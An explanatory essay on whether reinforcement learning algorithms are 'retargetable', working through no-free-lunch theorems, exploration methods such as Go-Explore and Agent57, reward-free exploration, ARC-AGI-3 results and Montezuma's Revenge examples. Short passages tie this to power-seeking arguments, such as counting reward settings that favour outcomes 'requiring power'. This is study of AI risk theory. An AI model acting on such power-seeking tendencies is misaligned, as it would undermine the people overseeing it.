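*DiscoGen* (2026) generates problems for systems that design learning algorithms. In one problem, the system develops an algorithm on the Atari games Breakout and Freeway and is then judged on hidden tasks. The best result on the hidden tasks, about 31 points in Asterix, came from a version that raised the Breakout score from about 70 to 83 and kept Freeway at about 62. The accompanying advice is not to improve one game at the other's expense. An automatic prompt-writing system wrote both the advice and this summary of the scores, so they are only weak evidence that doing well on both known games predicts success on new ones.

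### No free lunch

A family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems seems to contradict the idea of a generally good algorithm. Suppose three boxes contain 10, 5 and 0 coins, and a player may open two and keep the larger prize. The table compares two strategies over all six arrangements:

| Left | Middle | Right | Open left and right | Open left and middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
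| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each strategy wins 50 coins in total, an average of 8⅓. A player who looks in the first box before choosing the second does no better, because each of the two remaining prizes is equally likely to be in either remaining box.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all optimisation algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. A set closed under permutation contains the whole orbit of each of its members. Turner and Tadepalli count over sets of this kind. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) notes that no local search can beat blind search over all the permutations of a single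 function.

One reinforcement learning algorithm can be better than another across a whole orbit, despite the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems cover only algorithms that never try the same option twice, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that do repeat options don't all perform equally well on average. The theorems also assume that an algorithm can try any option directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn how to reach an outcome before it can find out its reward, and permuting the rewards leaves the rules of the environment unchanged. A robot that wanders at random down a long corridor keeps returning to the cells near its start, whereas one that walks to one end and then the other visits every cell, so it will find the reward wherever it is. An algorithm can do better over a whole orbit only by reaching more outcomes or wasting fewer attempts. If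 two algorithms can already try every outcome once with the same effort, neither will find the reward sooner on average.

A more practical objection is that specialized algorithms often perform better. EfficientZero kept its lead on the Atari benchmark that limits training data, using a more complicated design that includes a search through possible moves. Progress can also come from human knowledge. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft before improving its policy by reinforcement learning inside its world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Because such recordings show what people usually do in Minecraft, they would presumably help less with goals that players never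 pursue. So being "relatively task-agnostic" is a common and valuable feature of good algorithms, but an algorithm can be very useful without it.

### What real tasks have in common

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real tasks share structure, which an algorithm can exploit. In the first two rows of the table above, the prizes rise or fall steadily from left to right. If only those arrangements occurred, opening the left and right boxes would win 10 coins every time, while opening the left and middle boxes would win 7.5 on average.

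*On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* proves that very few sets of functions are closed under permutation. Take five outcomes that each have a reward of 0 or 1. There are 32 possible reward functions and about 4.3 billion non-empty sets of them, but only 63 of those sets are closed, because a closed set must include either all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. This count doesn't prove much by itself, since the problems people work on are not a random selection from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint give other reasons to think that practical problems are unlikely to form closed sets.

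Rearranging a function's inputs can also easily destroy its structure. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) considers functions that are sums of parts that each depend on only two variables. For six yes-or-no variables, the paper gives a rearrangement of the 64 possible inputs after which no such sum can represent the function.

Evidence from machine learning more broadly suggests that one preference for simplicity can help with many tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) finds that real datasets are highly compressible, unlike almost all uniformly random data, and that neural networks favour simple patterns even before training. This preference helps networks designed for images even on unrelated tabular data.

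This reply saves the premise but makes the next step harder to justify. In the box example, the strategy that gains on the two steady arrangements loses exactly as much on the other four. If a good algorithm can learn many tasks because of the structure in the tasks people set, its success on them gives little reason to expect success on permuted rewards, most of which lack that structure.

### From wanted tasks to permuted rewards

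A longer corridor, with 21 cells that each have a different reward, shows how large the gap can be. The robot starts in cell 2. A simple learner moves it to the neighbouring cell with the highest reward, and stops when neither neighbour has a higher reward than the current cell. If designers always make the rewards rise steadily from both sides towards the cell they want, the learner succeeds for all 21 possible targets, so it is perfectly task-agnostic on these tasks.

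Only about one in 49 trillion arrangements has this helpful shape. Over the whole orbit, the learner reaches the cell with the highest reward just 16 per cent of the time, because it usually gets stuck at a minor peak near the start. Suppose that the outcomes requiring power are in the far half, cells 11 to 21. A perfect maximizer would go there in 11 of every 21 arrangements. The simple learner gets there in only about one in 20 million, since the rewards have to rise at every step from cell 3 to cell 11. No permutation can map all the arrangements that favour the near half onto the much smaller number that favour the far half. The learner is therefore not retargetable from the near half to the far half, although a designer can send it to any cell in either half.

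The implication fails in the other direction too, since a rule that picks outcomes at random is retargetable and no use for any task.

A weaker link still holds. Turner and Tadepalli's stronger definition can apply to a limited class of reward functions, as long as every swap turns one member of the class into another. In the corridor, the class could contain only the arrangements in which reward rises steadily towards a target. Reversing the order of the rewards, so that cell 1 swaps with cell 21, cell 2 with cell 20 and so on, keeps this shape and moves every target in the near half to the far half. The learner is retargetable within this class, and about 59 per cent of the arrangements lead it to the far half.

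The same reasoning works for any algorithm that reliably achieves the best-rewarded outcome for every reward function in some class. Such an algorithm is retargetable from A to B by any swap that stays inside the class and always moves the best-rewarded outcome from A to B. Anyone who uses this version of the argument has to say which reward functions designers would really use and show that the class contains such swaps. The resulting majority is a majority of that class only.

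That condition is hard to meet for real tasks. Lehman points out that nobody has solved the problem of designing robust reward functions for complex real-world tasks, so the rewards people use also depend on what they know how to specify. In Minecraft there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose 12 rewarded items out of 400, and Hafner and colleagues tested one of them, a sequence that people had designed to lead to diamonds. If they moved the last reward from the diamond to a cactus, which grows in deserts, the other eleven rewards would still draw the agent towards mining, so it might well fail to learn to collect the cactus.

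## How exploration decides which tasks can be learned

Exploration limits retargeting in practice because most reinforcement learning algorithms discover where the reward is only when the agent stumbles on it. If the designer moves the reward somewhere the agent never reaches during training, the agent won't learn to pursue it. This is why Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since such algorithms have a "greater capability to explore".

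### Rewards that training never reaches

A short argument makes this limit exact. Suppose two training runs use the same random numbers, and their reward functions R and R′ differ only in the reward for one outcome. Until the agent reaches that outcome, both runs produce the same observations, the same rewards and the same changes to the policy. If the agent never reaches it, both runs end with the same policy. So if p is the probability that training ever reaches the outcome, then for any set of outcomes A,

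$$\left|f(A\mid R)-f(A\mid R')\right|\ \le\ p$$

In the corridor with twenty moves, a robot that moves at random reaches the far end in one run out of about 3.5 billion. If training lasts 1,000 runs and there is no other reward, p is about one in 3.5 million. A designer who puts a reward at the far end therefore changes the behaviour of at most one trained robot in 3.5 million, however large the reward is.

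A trained agent may still go somewhere it never went in training. For example, a neural network that has learned to pick up one key may head for another key it has never seen. But it would do so regardless of the reward for the second key, so the designer can't use that reward to steer it.

Designers can avoid the limit by placing smaller rewards along the way, as Hafner and colleagues did when they trained DreamerV3 to collect diamonds, or by showing the agent a demonstration. A planning program that has the rules of the game and the reward function can also calculate where to go without having been there, so the limit applies only to learners that find out about a reward by receiving it.

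### Five arms and a hundred trials

Even crude exploration is enough when every outcome is one step away. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a bandit problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses which of five arms to pull, each with a fixed payoff. The learner pulls the arm it currently believes is best with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random. Because the payoffs are fixed, the learner knows what an arm is worth after pulling it once.

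In the worst case, the best arm never happens to be the learner's favourite, so the learner can find it only by exploring. The chance of that on any one trial is ε/4. The chance of missing the best arm on all T trials is therefore at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{T}$$

For ε = 0.1 and T = 100, this is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. For ε = 0.01, it is 78 per cent, and the learner needs about 1,000 trials to reduce it to 8 per cent.

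The learner can be retargetable even when it is far from certain to find the best arm. At ε = 0.1, the bound falls below one half after 28 trials. From then on, the best arm is the most likely result, however five different payoffs are assigned to the arms. By the same count as for the corridor's five cells, the learner is fourfold retargetable from any one arm to the other four.

A learner can also explore without any randomness. Suppose it initially estimates that every arm gives a reward of 100, when none gives more than 10. Each arm it tries is worse than expected, so it moves on to the next, and after five trials it has tried them all. Many later methods build on this idea of making unfamiliar options look attractive.

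### Long sequences and rare actions

Now suppose the reward comes only after 20 correct choices in a row, each among five actions. An agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 5²⁰ attempts, or once in 95 trillion. A simulator that ran a million attempts per second would take about three years on average to produce one success. With 30 choices, it would take almost 30 million years.

The task becomes easy if the agent can keep its progress. If a wrong choice ends the attempt, but the agent can start the next one from the furthest point it has reached, it needs five tries on average for each step, or 100 in total. The agent still receives no reward until the end, but it must be able to recognise that it has got further and return to that point.

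A reward can be hard to find even in a one-step task if few actions lead to it. In an example of Turner's, an agent chooses once among a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between candy and a hug. An agent that chooses at random needs about 350 billion tries to have a 50% chance of finding the chocolate.

This changes how many reward settings lead to each outcome. If candy, chocolate and a hug have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that knows about all three ends up with chocolate or a hug in four of the six arrangements, and with candy in two. An agent that has found only the candy and the hug takes the better of those, which is candy in three arrangements and a hug in three. The two-to-one majority disappears, even though the environment and the set of possible rewards are the same. With unlimited training, a standard algorithm would eventually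 find the chocolate, and the majority would return.

### Bonuses for novelty

Montezuma's Revenge became the usual test of exploration because its rewards are far apart. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player earns the first points by picking up a key, and to reach it has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. DQN, a DeepMind algorithm that learned to play many other Atari games well, scored zero after 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play. It explored much as the bandit learner does, by occasionally pressing a random button.

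One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching places it has rarely visited. If the bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of visits, it starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 on the fourth visit and 1/10 on the hundredth. The agent therefore has a reason to move on even when it earns no points. But counting visits works badly in a video game, where almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels and so counts as new.

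*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces a substitute for counting. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers, and a second network is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent sees. The second network's predictions become accurate for familiar screens and remain poor for unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus.

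The fixed network avoids a problem with earlier curiosity bonuses, which rewarded the agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck watching random noise, which it will never learn to predict. With the new bonus, the agent scored about 8,150 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, and occasionally completed the first level.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of novelty bonuses, detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent might explore part of the left wing of a building, then find more novelty in the right wing and spend a long time there. By the time it has exhausted the right wing, it may have forgotten how to get back to where it left off, and the entrance to the left wing no longer earns a bonus. Derailment happens when an agent explores on the way to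 a distant place and so fails to reach it. If the trip takes 100 precise actions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one that ruins the trip, the agent arrives in only about one attempt in 170.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and goes back to one of them before it starts to explore. In the simplest version for Atari games, it repeats the following steps:

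1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Restore the game to the exact state saved there.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the agent moves in a consistent direction.
4. Shrink each new screen to a small, coarse greyscale picture. Screens that produce the same picture count as the same place, or "cell".
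5. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has reached an old cell with a higher score or in fewer steps, replace the old route.

This produces a list of button presses that leads to a high score, but the list works only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. Go-Explore therefore has another phase, which trains a policy to match or beat the recorded route while the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Training starts close to the end of the route, and the starting point moves back a little each time the agent does well, until the agent can play the whole route. This keeps the reward close enough for the agent to find at each stage.

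On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore's final policies scored 43,791 on average, almost four times the previous best under the same test conditions. On Pitfall, another game with sparse rewards, earlier algorithms had scored nothing under those conditions, but Go-Explore slightly exceeded the human average.

Go-Explore's most important advantage was the ability to restore saved states, which let it return to them without fail. This is impossible in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, and that a policy can return the agent instead. Another version of Go-Explore, which learns to travel back to a chosen cell by playing, scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. When the agent also used its learned skills to explore, it eventually discovered over four times as many new cells as it did with random actions.

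The version with the learned policy had another kind of help, which Ecoffet and colleagues call domain knowledge. Small hand-written programs read the room, the level, the agent's position and the keys it held from the screen, and the cells recorded these instead of shrunken screens. Combining this information with saved states raised the average score to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Only a time limit kept the score from going higher, and without it one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play.

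Domain knowledge can both help and hinder retargeting. It determines which differences between situations the algorithm records, and those are the ones that matter for the game's usual score. If a designer instead rewarded something the cells leave out, such as a particular enemy position, the archive would not record progress towards it.

The best evidence that Go-Explore can be retargeted comes from a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it received a reward only when the object was on the target shelf. PPO, the standard general-purpose algorithm, never received a reward in a billion frames, and neither did an algorithm with a novelty bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves with about a fiftieth as much experience, and its final policies succeeded 99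 per cent of the time for each shelf.

Here researchers moved a sparse reward among four outcomes in one environment, and the trained behaviour followed it each time. They also changed the cells slightly to suit the target, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of the reward. For the two shelves with doors, the cells included the positions of the door and its latch.

The original study, *Go-Explore* (2019), covered only Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Its average scores on Montezuma's Revenge were 43,763 without domain knowledge and 666,474 with it. The later study, published in *Nature* in 2021, extended the method to eleven difficult Atari games, adjusted the size of the shrunken screens automatically, and added the robot arm and the version that returns by playing. The Montezuma's Revenge score without domain knowledge hardly changed, so the main advance was showing how widely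 the method works and that it doesn't depend on saved states.

### Agent57

At about the same time, DeepMind produced Agent57, which used neither saved states nor domain knowledge. It was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set (Badia, Piot et al., 2020).

Agent57 uses two novelty bonuses. One is random network distillation, which fades slowly over training. The other compares the current situation with a memory of the current game only, and resets when a new game begins. This second bonus reduces detachment, because the entrance to the left wing counts as novel again in each game.

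The agent also learns a family of policies, from ones that mostly seek novelty to ones that mostly seek points. A bandit controller chooses among them, favouring those that have recently scored well. It soon settles on policies that pursue points when a game gives frequent rewards, but in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the agent can keep exploring for much longer.

This took an enormous amount of experience, close to 80 billion frames for the slowest game. In 2022, a DeepMind successor called MEME reached the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer. The table compares average scores on Montezuma's Revenge:

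| Player | Special help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 0 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | none | about 8,150 |
| Agent57 | none | about 9,350 |
| Go-Explore | saved states | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, returning by playing | domain knowledge | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore | saved states and domain knowledge | 1,731,645 |

The scores are not strictly comparable because, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, Agent57 played an easier version of the games with almost no randomness. But the table still shows how much the result depends on help specific to this game. Agent57's lower score may be better evidence about retargeting, since its designers didn't build in the knowledge that rooms and keys matter.

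### Exploring before the reward is known

All of these agents explore with a single reward function. If designers wanted to retarget an algorithm many times, it would be more efficient for the agent to explore the environment once and reuse what it learned. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is possible.

The setting is a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and runs of H steps. For each state, the algorithm first sets a reward only for reaching that state and learns a policy that gets there about as often as possible. It then follows policies picked at random from this set, tries different actions, and records what happens. From these records it estimates the probability of each next state. Once it is given a reward function, the algorithm plans with these estimates and needs no further experience.

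With high probability, the guarantee holds for every reward function at once, as long as the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Whichever one the designer chooses, the resulting policy's value is within ε of the best possible, where ε is the permitted error, not the exploration rate. The algorithm can neglect states that every policy has only a tiny chance of reaching, because a reward there would add very little to any policy's value.

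The number of runs it needs grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{S^{2}A}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

multiplied by a power of H. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the cost. When the reward is known in advance, the best algorithms need a number of runs that grows with S instead of S². In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward can thus cost roughly 1,000 times as much as learning for one. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor of S².

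This is the clearest theoretical support for a link between exploration and retargetability. Suppose an agent can reach any of three outcomes with certainty, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order. If its policy is within 0.05 of the best possible value, it must reach the best outcome at least 90 per cent of the time, because any other outcome gives at least 0.5 less reward. This holds for every ordering of the rewards, so the agent behaves almost like a perfect maximizer and is retargetable in the same way. The rewards don't need shaping or a pattern that a person would recognise.

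The amount of exploration required limits the result. In the task with 20 correct choices, if every mistake sends the agent back to the start, there are only about 20 states to learn about, and the method avoids searching through 95 trillion sequences. But if every sequence of choices leads to a different state, there are trillions of states. The exploration required also grows in proportion to the number of actions, so Turner's trillion actions remain a problem. Montezuma's Revenge has far too many possible screens for an algorithm that treats each one as a separate state, so practical methods such as Go-Explore have to group them.

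### Games without instructions

By 2026, the hardest tests of exploration involved games that the player had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a collection of such games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the games don't provide rules, a stated goal or rewards for partial progress. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses on each level with the number people used when they first played the game, so an agent can't do well by trying millions of actions.

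The scores of leading models rose from almost nothing to 100 per cent in eight months:

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept | 100% |

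A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and sends its actions back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that it used this second kind of harness.

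The model behind the September score reached 62.7 per cent without the special harness, far above July's best verified score of 7.78 per cent, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing the September score to the software around the model. But memory clearly matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to rediscover what it already knew, like an agent without Go-Explore's archive.

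These systems explore very differently from the Atari agents. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the workings of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Zeng and colleagues built this approach into a harness that has a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without changing the model, although games with low scores got a second attempt and the better result counted.

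Smaller systems can do this too. For *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) entered a contest with a version of an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions, and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The entry scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Faisal reports that the contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent in the final results.

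An agent that can form and test hypotheses doesn't have to search through trillions of sequences of actions. If it sees a key and a locked door, it can guess that the key opens the door and test this with a few actions. At least in small artificial worlds, this makes it much harder to argue that AI systems are harmless because they can't discover long, complicated plans.

The scores are weaker evidence about arbitrary rewards. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, and the designers based the games on basic knowledge that people share, so a person might guess the goals. If the winning state were instead one meaningless arrangement of coloured squares, a good guesser would have no advantage until it found that arrangement by search. Most of the permuted rewards in Turner and Tadepalli's count are more like this arbitrary goal than like opening a door with a key.

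The exploration in ARC-AGI-3 is also done by a finished policy, whereas retargetability is a property of the training process. The two are connected because training can reinforce only what the agent does. If a model already explores well when its training begins, it will find rewards that random actions would never have reached. But the same limit applies to language models, since training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces.

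## Redirecting an algorithm in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. They argue that changing the reward can't get a DQN agent out of the room, because DQN explores too poorly, but that it probably can get a Go-Explore agent out. They consider several kinds of reward function, and the argument works better for some than for others.

### The first room and the items beyond it

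The player controls an explorer called Panama Joe, who starts on a platform above a ladder. Joe has to get past a creature to reach the key, then go back to open one of two doors (Bellemare et al., 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*). The first level has 23 more rooms, arranged in a pyramid, and Joe completes it by reaching a treasure room in the bottom row.

More keys lie beyond the doors, along with swords that kill some of the creatures, torches that light up dark rooms, and amulets that make the creatures harmless for a few seconds. According to the manual for Parker Brothers' *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), a key stays in the inventory until Joe uses it, a torch lasts for the rest of the level, and Joe can carry at most five items. The manual covers versions for other machines, not the Atari 2600 version that researchers use. According to TASVideos' *Montezuma's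 Revenge*, amulets take effect as soon as Joe picks them up in every version but one.

### Moving the reward from the start to the end

Suppose the designers give the agent 1 point for being in the initial state and nothing for any other state. Turner and Tadepalli expect any reasonable algorithm to learn to stay put, which is the best policy. The designers then swap the rewards of the initial state and the end of the game. The best policy is now to win, and the agent gets no reward until it has taken a very long series of correct actions.

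A weak algorithm never finds that reward, so it trains the same policy as it would with no reward at all. Although the first setting favours staying, swapping the rewards doesn't make the algorithm favour winning, and neither do other permutations, since they only move the single point to some other state. The weak algorithm is therefore not retargetable from staying to winning. A strong explorer would eventually reach the end, receive the point and learn to repeat this. Turner and Tadepalli note that a training method this effective could be useful for real-world tasks, and that many researchers are trying to develop one.

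This swap pairs one reward function that favours staying with one that favours winning, so n = 1 and the swap alone doesn't create a majority. The majority comes from all the other states that could have the point instead. A perfect agent would stay put for only one of these reward functions and go elsewhere for the rest.

An experimenter would have to define the two states more carefully. The creature in the first room keeps moving, so the exact opening state doesn't last even if Joe stands still. The reward would have to depend on Joe's position instead. The end of the game is also unclear, because the treasure room drops Joe into the next level, as AtariProtos describes. Reaching the first treasure room would be a reasonable substitute.

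Some evidence suggests that a good explorer could get that far without earning points on the way. In one experiment in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, agents received only the novelty bonus and no information about the score, and in one training run they found 21 rooms. Their scores still rose for a while, because the agents needed things like keys to reach new rooms.

### A reward for any final screen

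Turner and Tadepalli next suppose that the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, and that designers can assign any number to any screen. They consider an ideal agent that always reaches the screen with the highest reward. Some final screens are possible only if Joe has left the first room, and far more of them than of the others, because they can show other rooms, other scores and other collections of items. The appendix proves that the ideal agent is n-fold retargetable towards leaving, with

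$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{|O_{\text{leave}}|}{|O_{\text{stay}}|}\right\rfloor$$

Here O_leave is the set of screens that require leaving, and O_stay is the set of all other reachable screens. If O_leave contained a million screens and O_stay contained 10,000, n would be 100, and at least 99 per cent of each orbit would favour leaving or be tied. Turner and Tadepalli don't count the screens, but it seems safe to assume the ratio is large.

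Joe could also leave the room, come back, and reach a screen he could have reached without leaving. The proof counts these cases as staying, so it can only underestimate how often Joe leaves.

How often the agent keeps Joe alive depends heavily on whether designers assign rewards to final screens or to actions. Suppose Joe will die unless the first action is "down". If designers assign five different rewards to the five possible first actions, "down" gets the highest reward in only one fifth of the arrangements, so Joe usually dies when the agent picks the best-rewarded action. If they assign the rewards to final screens, then in most arrangements the highest reward goes to a screen that Joe must be alive to reach, so the ideal agent chooses "down".

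Nobody could build this ideal agent by brute force, since there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of 1,000 actions. The reward functions are also unrealistic. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that most would look like random noise to a person, so they turn to a simpler kind.

### A reward for items

In this version, each kind of item has a weight, and the reward at the end of the episode is the total weight of the items in Joe's inventory:

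$$R=\alpha_{\text{key}}k+\alpha_{\text{sword}}s+\alpha_{\text{torch}}t+\alpha_{\text{amulet}}m$$

The letters k, s, t and m stand for the number of each item. If the four weights all differ, designers can assign them to the items in 24 ways.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN stays in the first room whatever the weights are. DQN scored zero on the game, and picking up the first key earns points, so they infer that it never got the key. All the other items are behind doors that the key opens, so DQN never got those either. Its rewards would therefore have been zero under any weights, and training would have produced the same policy. This is the previous section's limit on unreached rewards, with the probability of reaching them set to zero.

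That probability is probably not exactly zero. Bellemare and colleagues trained a later variant of DQN without a novelty bonus, and after 50 million frames it had reached two rooms, so it must have picked up the key and opened a door at least once. In their results table, a DQN baseline also has an average score of 0.02 on a version of the game with some randomness, so it occasionally scored. If the agent reaches the key even once during training, the weights can affect the policy, and the argument is no longer exact.

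The conclusion is still very likely right. The ordinary score rewards the agent as soon as it picks up the key, and DQN failed to learn from that reward. A reward that comes only at the end of the episode should be harder to learn from.

There is also good evidence that the problem is exploration and not some other weakness of DQN. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compares several exploration methods using the same learner, an improved DQN called Rainbow. Rainbow did poorly when it explored by taking occasional random actions, but consistently reached 2,500 points with other methods.

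### Three more rooms

Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms to the right of the first one, where it can find a sword and another key. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the weights are positive and all different. They reason that if the agent stays in the first room, a key must be worth more than a sword, because otherwise the agent would leave to get the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the sword worth more, so the agent leaves.

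The table shows the reward for each final inventory before and after such a swap:

| Inventory | Does Joe have to leave? | Key 5, sword 2 | Key 2, sword 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | 0 | 0 |
| key | no | 5 | 2 |
| sword | yes | 2 | 5 |
| sword and key | yes | 7 | 7 |

The argument compares the two middle rows, but the bottom row has the highest reward in both columns. With positive weights, a sword and a key are always worth more than a key alone. A perfect optimizer would therefore leave the room both before and after the swap. It meets the definition of retargetability, but only because no positive weights make it stay, so there is no case in which the swap must change its choice.

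The swap does matter for a less capable agent. An algorithm might learn to get the sword or to keep the first key, but not to find a second key after using the first on a door. It would then have to choose between the middle two rows, and swapping the weights would change its choice.

Negative weights can also make a difference. If a key is worth 5 and a sword −2, the best inventory in the table is a key alone, which Joe can get without leaving. After the swap, the best is a sword alone, and Joe has to leave to get it.

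However, if all the weights are negative, the best inventory is an empty one, and no permutation changes that. A learner that gains nothing by moving will probably stay in the first room with any such weights, so it can't be retargetable over all possible weights. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about weights that are all zero. Anyone who claims that a real algorithm is retargetable in this game therefore has to specify which weights are allowed.

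### Why at least three quarters favour leaving

The appendix also considers an ideal agent that can collect items anywhere in the level. It proves that this agent is threefold retargetable towards leaving, so that at least three quarters of each orbit of positive weights favour leaving or are tied. The proof has three main steps:

1. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with either one key or nothing. Nothing is never best when the weights are positive, so a single key must be at least as good as any other inventory. In particular, a key must be worth at least as much as a sword, a torch or an amulet.
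2. Suppose the agent could finish with only one item. A key would then have the highest weight in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and another item would in the other 18. Swapping the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet turns each of the 6 into three different arrangements that favour leaving.
3. The agent can in fact finish with other combinations of items, but all of these require leaving the room. Adding them can only make leaving more attractive.

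The result is correct for positive weights, although Turner and Tadepalli state it for all weights. But three quarters is a large underestimate. If Joe can finish with a sword and a key, as they assume in the case with three more rooms, the ideal agent leaves under all 24 arrangements. Even if designers cared only about keys, the agent would leave whenever it could return with more than one.

The torch and the sword are fairly easy to keep until the end, but Joe would have to pick up an amulet in the last few seconds. An ideal agent could time this, but if a real one couldn't, only two of the swaps would be useful, and the guaranteed share would fall from three quarters to two thirds.

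Positive item weights are therefore a poor test of what retargetability does. They reward the agent for collecting items, and almost all the items are outside the first room. An agent that maximizes such a reward leaves that room because more items always mean more reward, and it would do so even if nobody permuted the weights.

### A reward for reaching a place

The conclusion that DQN isn't retargetable here also depends on rewarding only items. If designers instead rewarded the agent for standing at the bottom of the first ladder, DQN would probably find that reward by chance and learn to go there. If they moved the reward to the far end of the starting platform, a newly trained agent would probably go there instead. So DQN may well be retargetable between places that are easy to reach, even though it isn't retargetable from staying in the room to leaving it.

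A single reward in the next room wouldn't help much, since DQN would still have to get the key and open a door before it received anything. A series of rewards along the route could work, because each would be within reach of the last. So DQN can't be redirected out of the room with particular kinds of reward function, but a designer who is free to use other kinds might be able to redirect it.

A novelty bonus, given for unfamiliar screens, makes the boundary between reward and algorithm even less clear. With the bonus, the DQN variant reached 15 rooms in 50 million frames, up from two without it. Either a changed reward or a better algorithm got the agent out of the room, depending on which of the two the bonus counts as part of. Turner and Tadepalli's argument needs the bonus to be part of the algorithm, since a bonus that shrinks with every visit is not a fixed set of values that designers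 can reassign among outcomes.

### Is Go-Explore retargetable in this game?

Turner and Tadepalli write that Go-Explore is "probably good at exploring even given sparse featurized reward", meaning the reward for items. This is a conjecture based on Go-Explore's performance with the ordinary score, not a result of training it with different weights.

The conjecture is reasonable because Go-Explore can find new places without any reward, and the robot-arm experiment described earlier shows that it can follow a sparse reward to different targets. But its success with one reward doesn't guarantee success with another. The version with domain knowledge records Joe's keys but not torches, and a small item may not be visible on the other version's shrunken screens. Either version could therefore miss progress towards a particular set of items.

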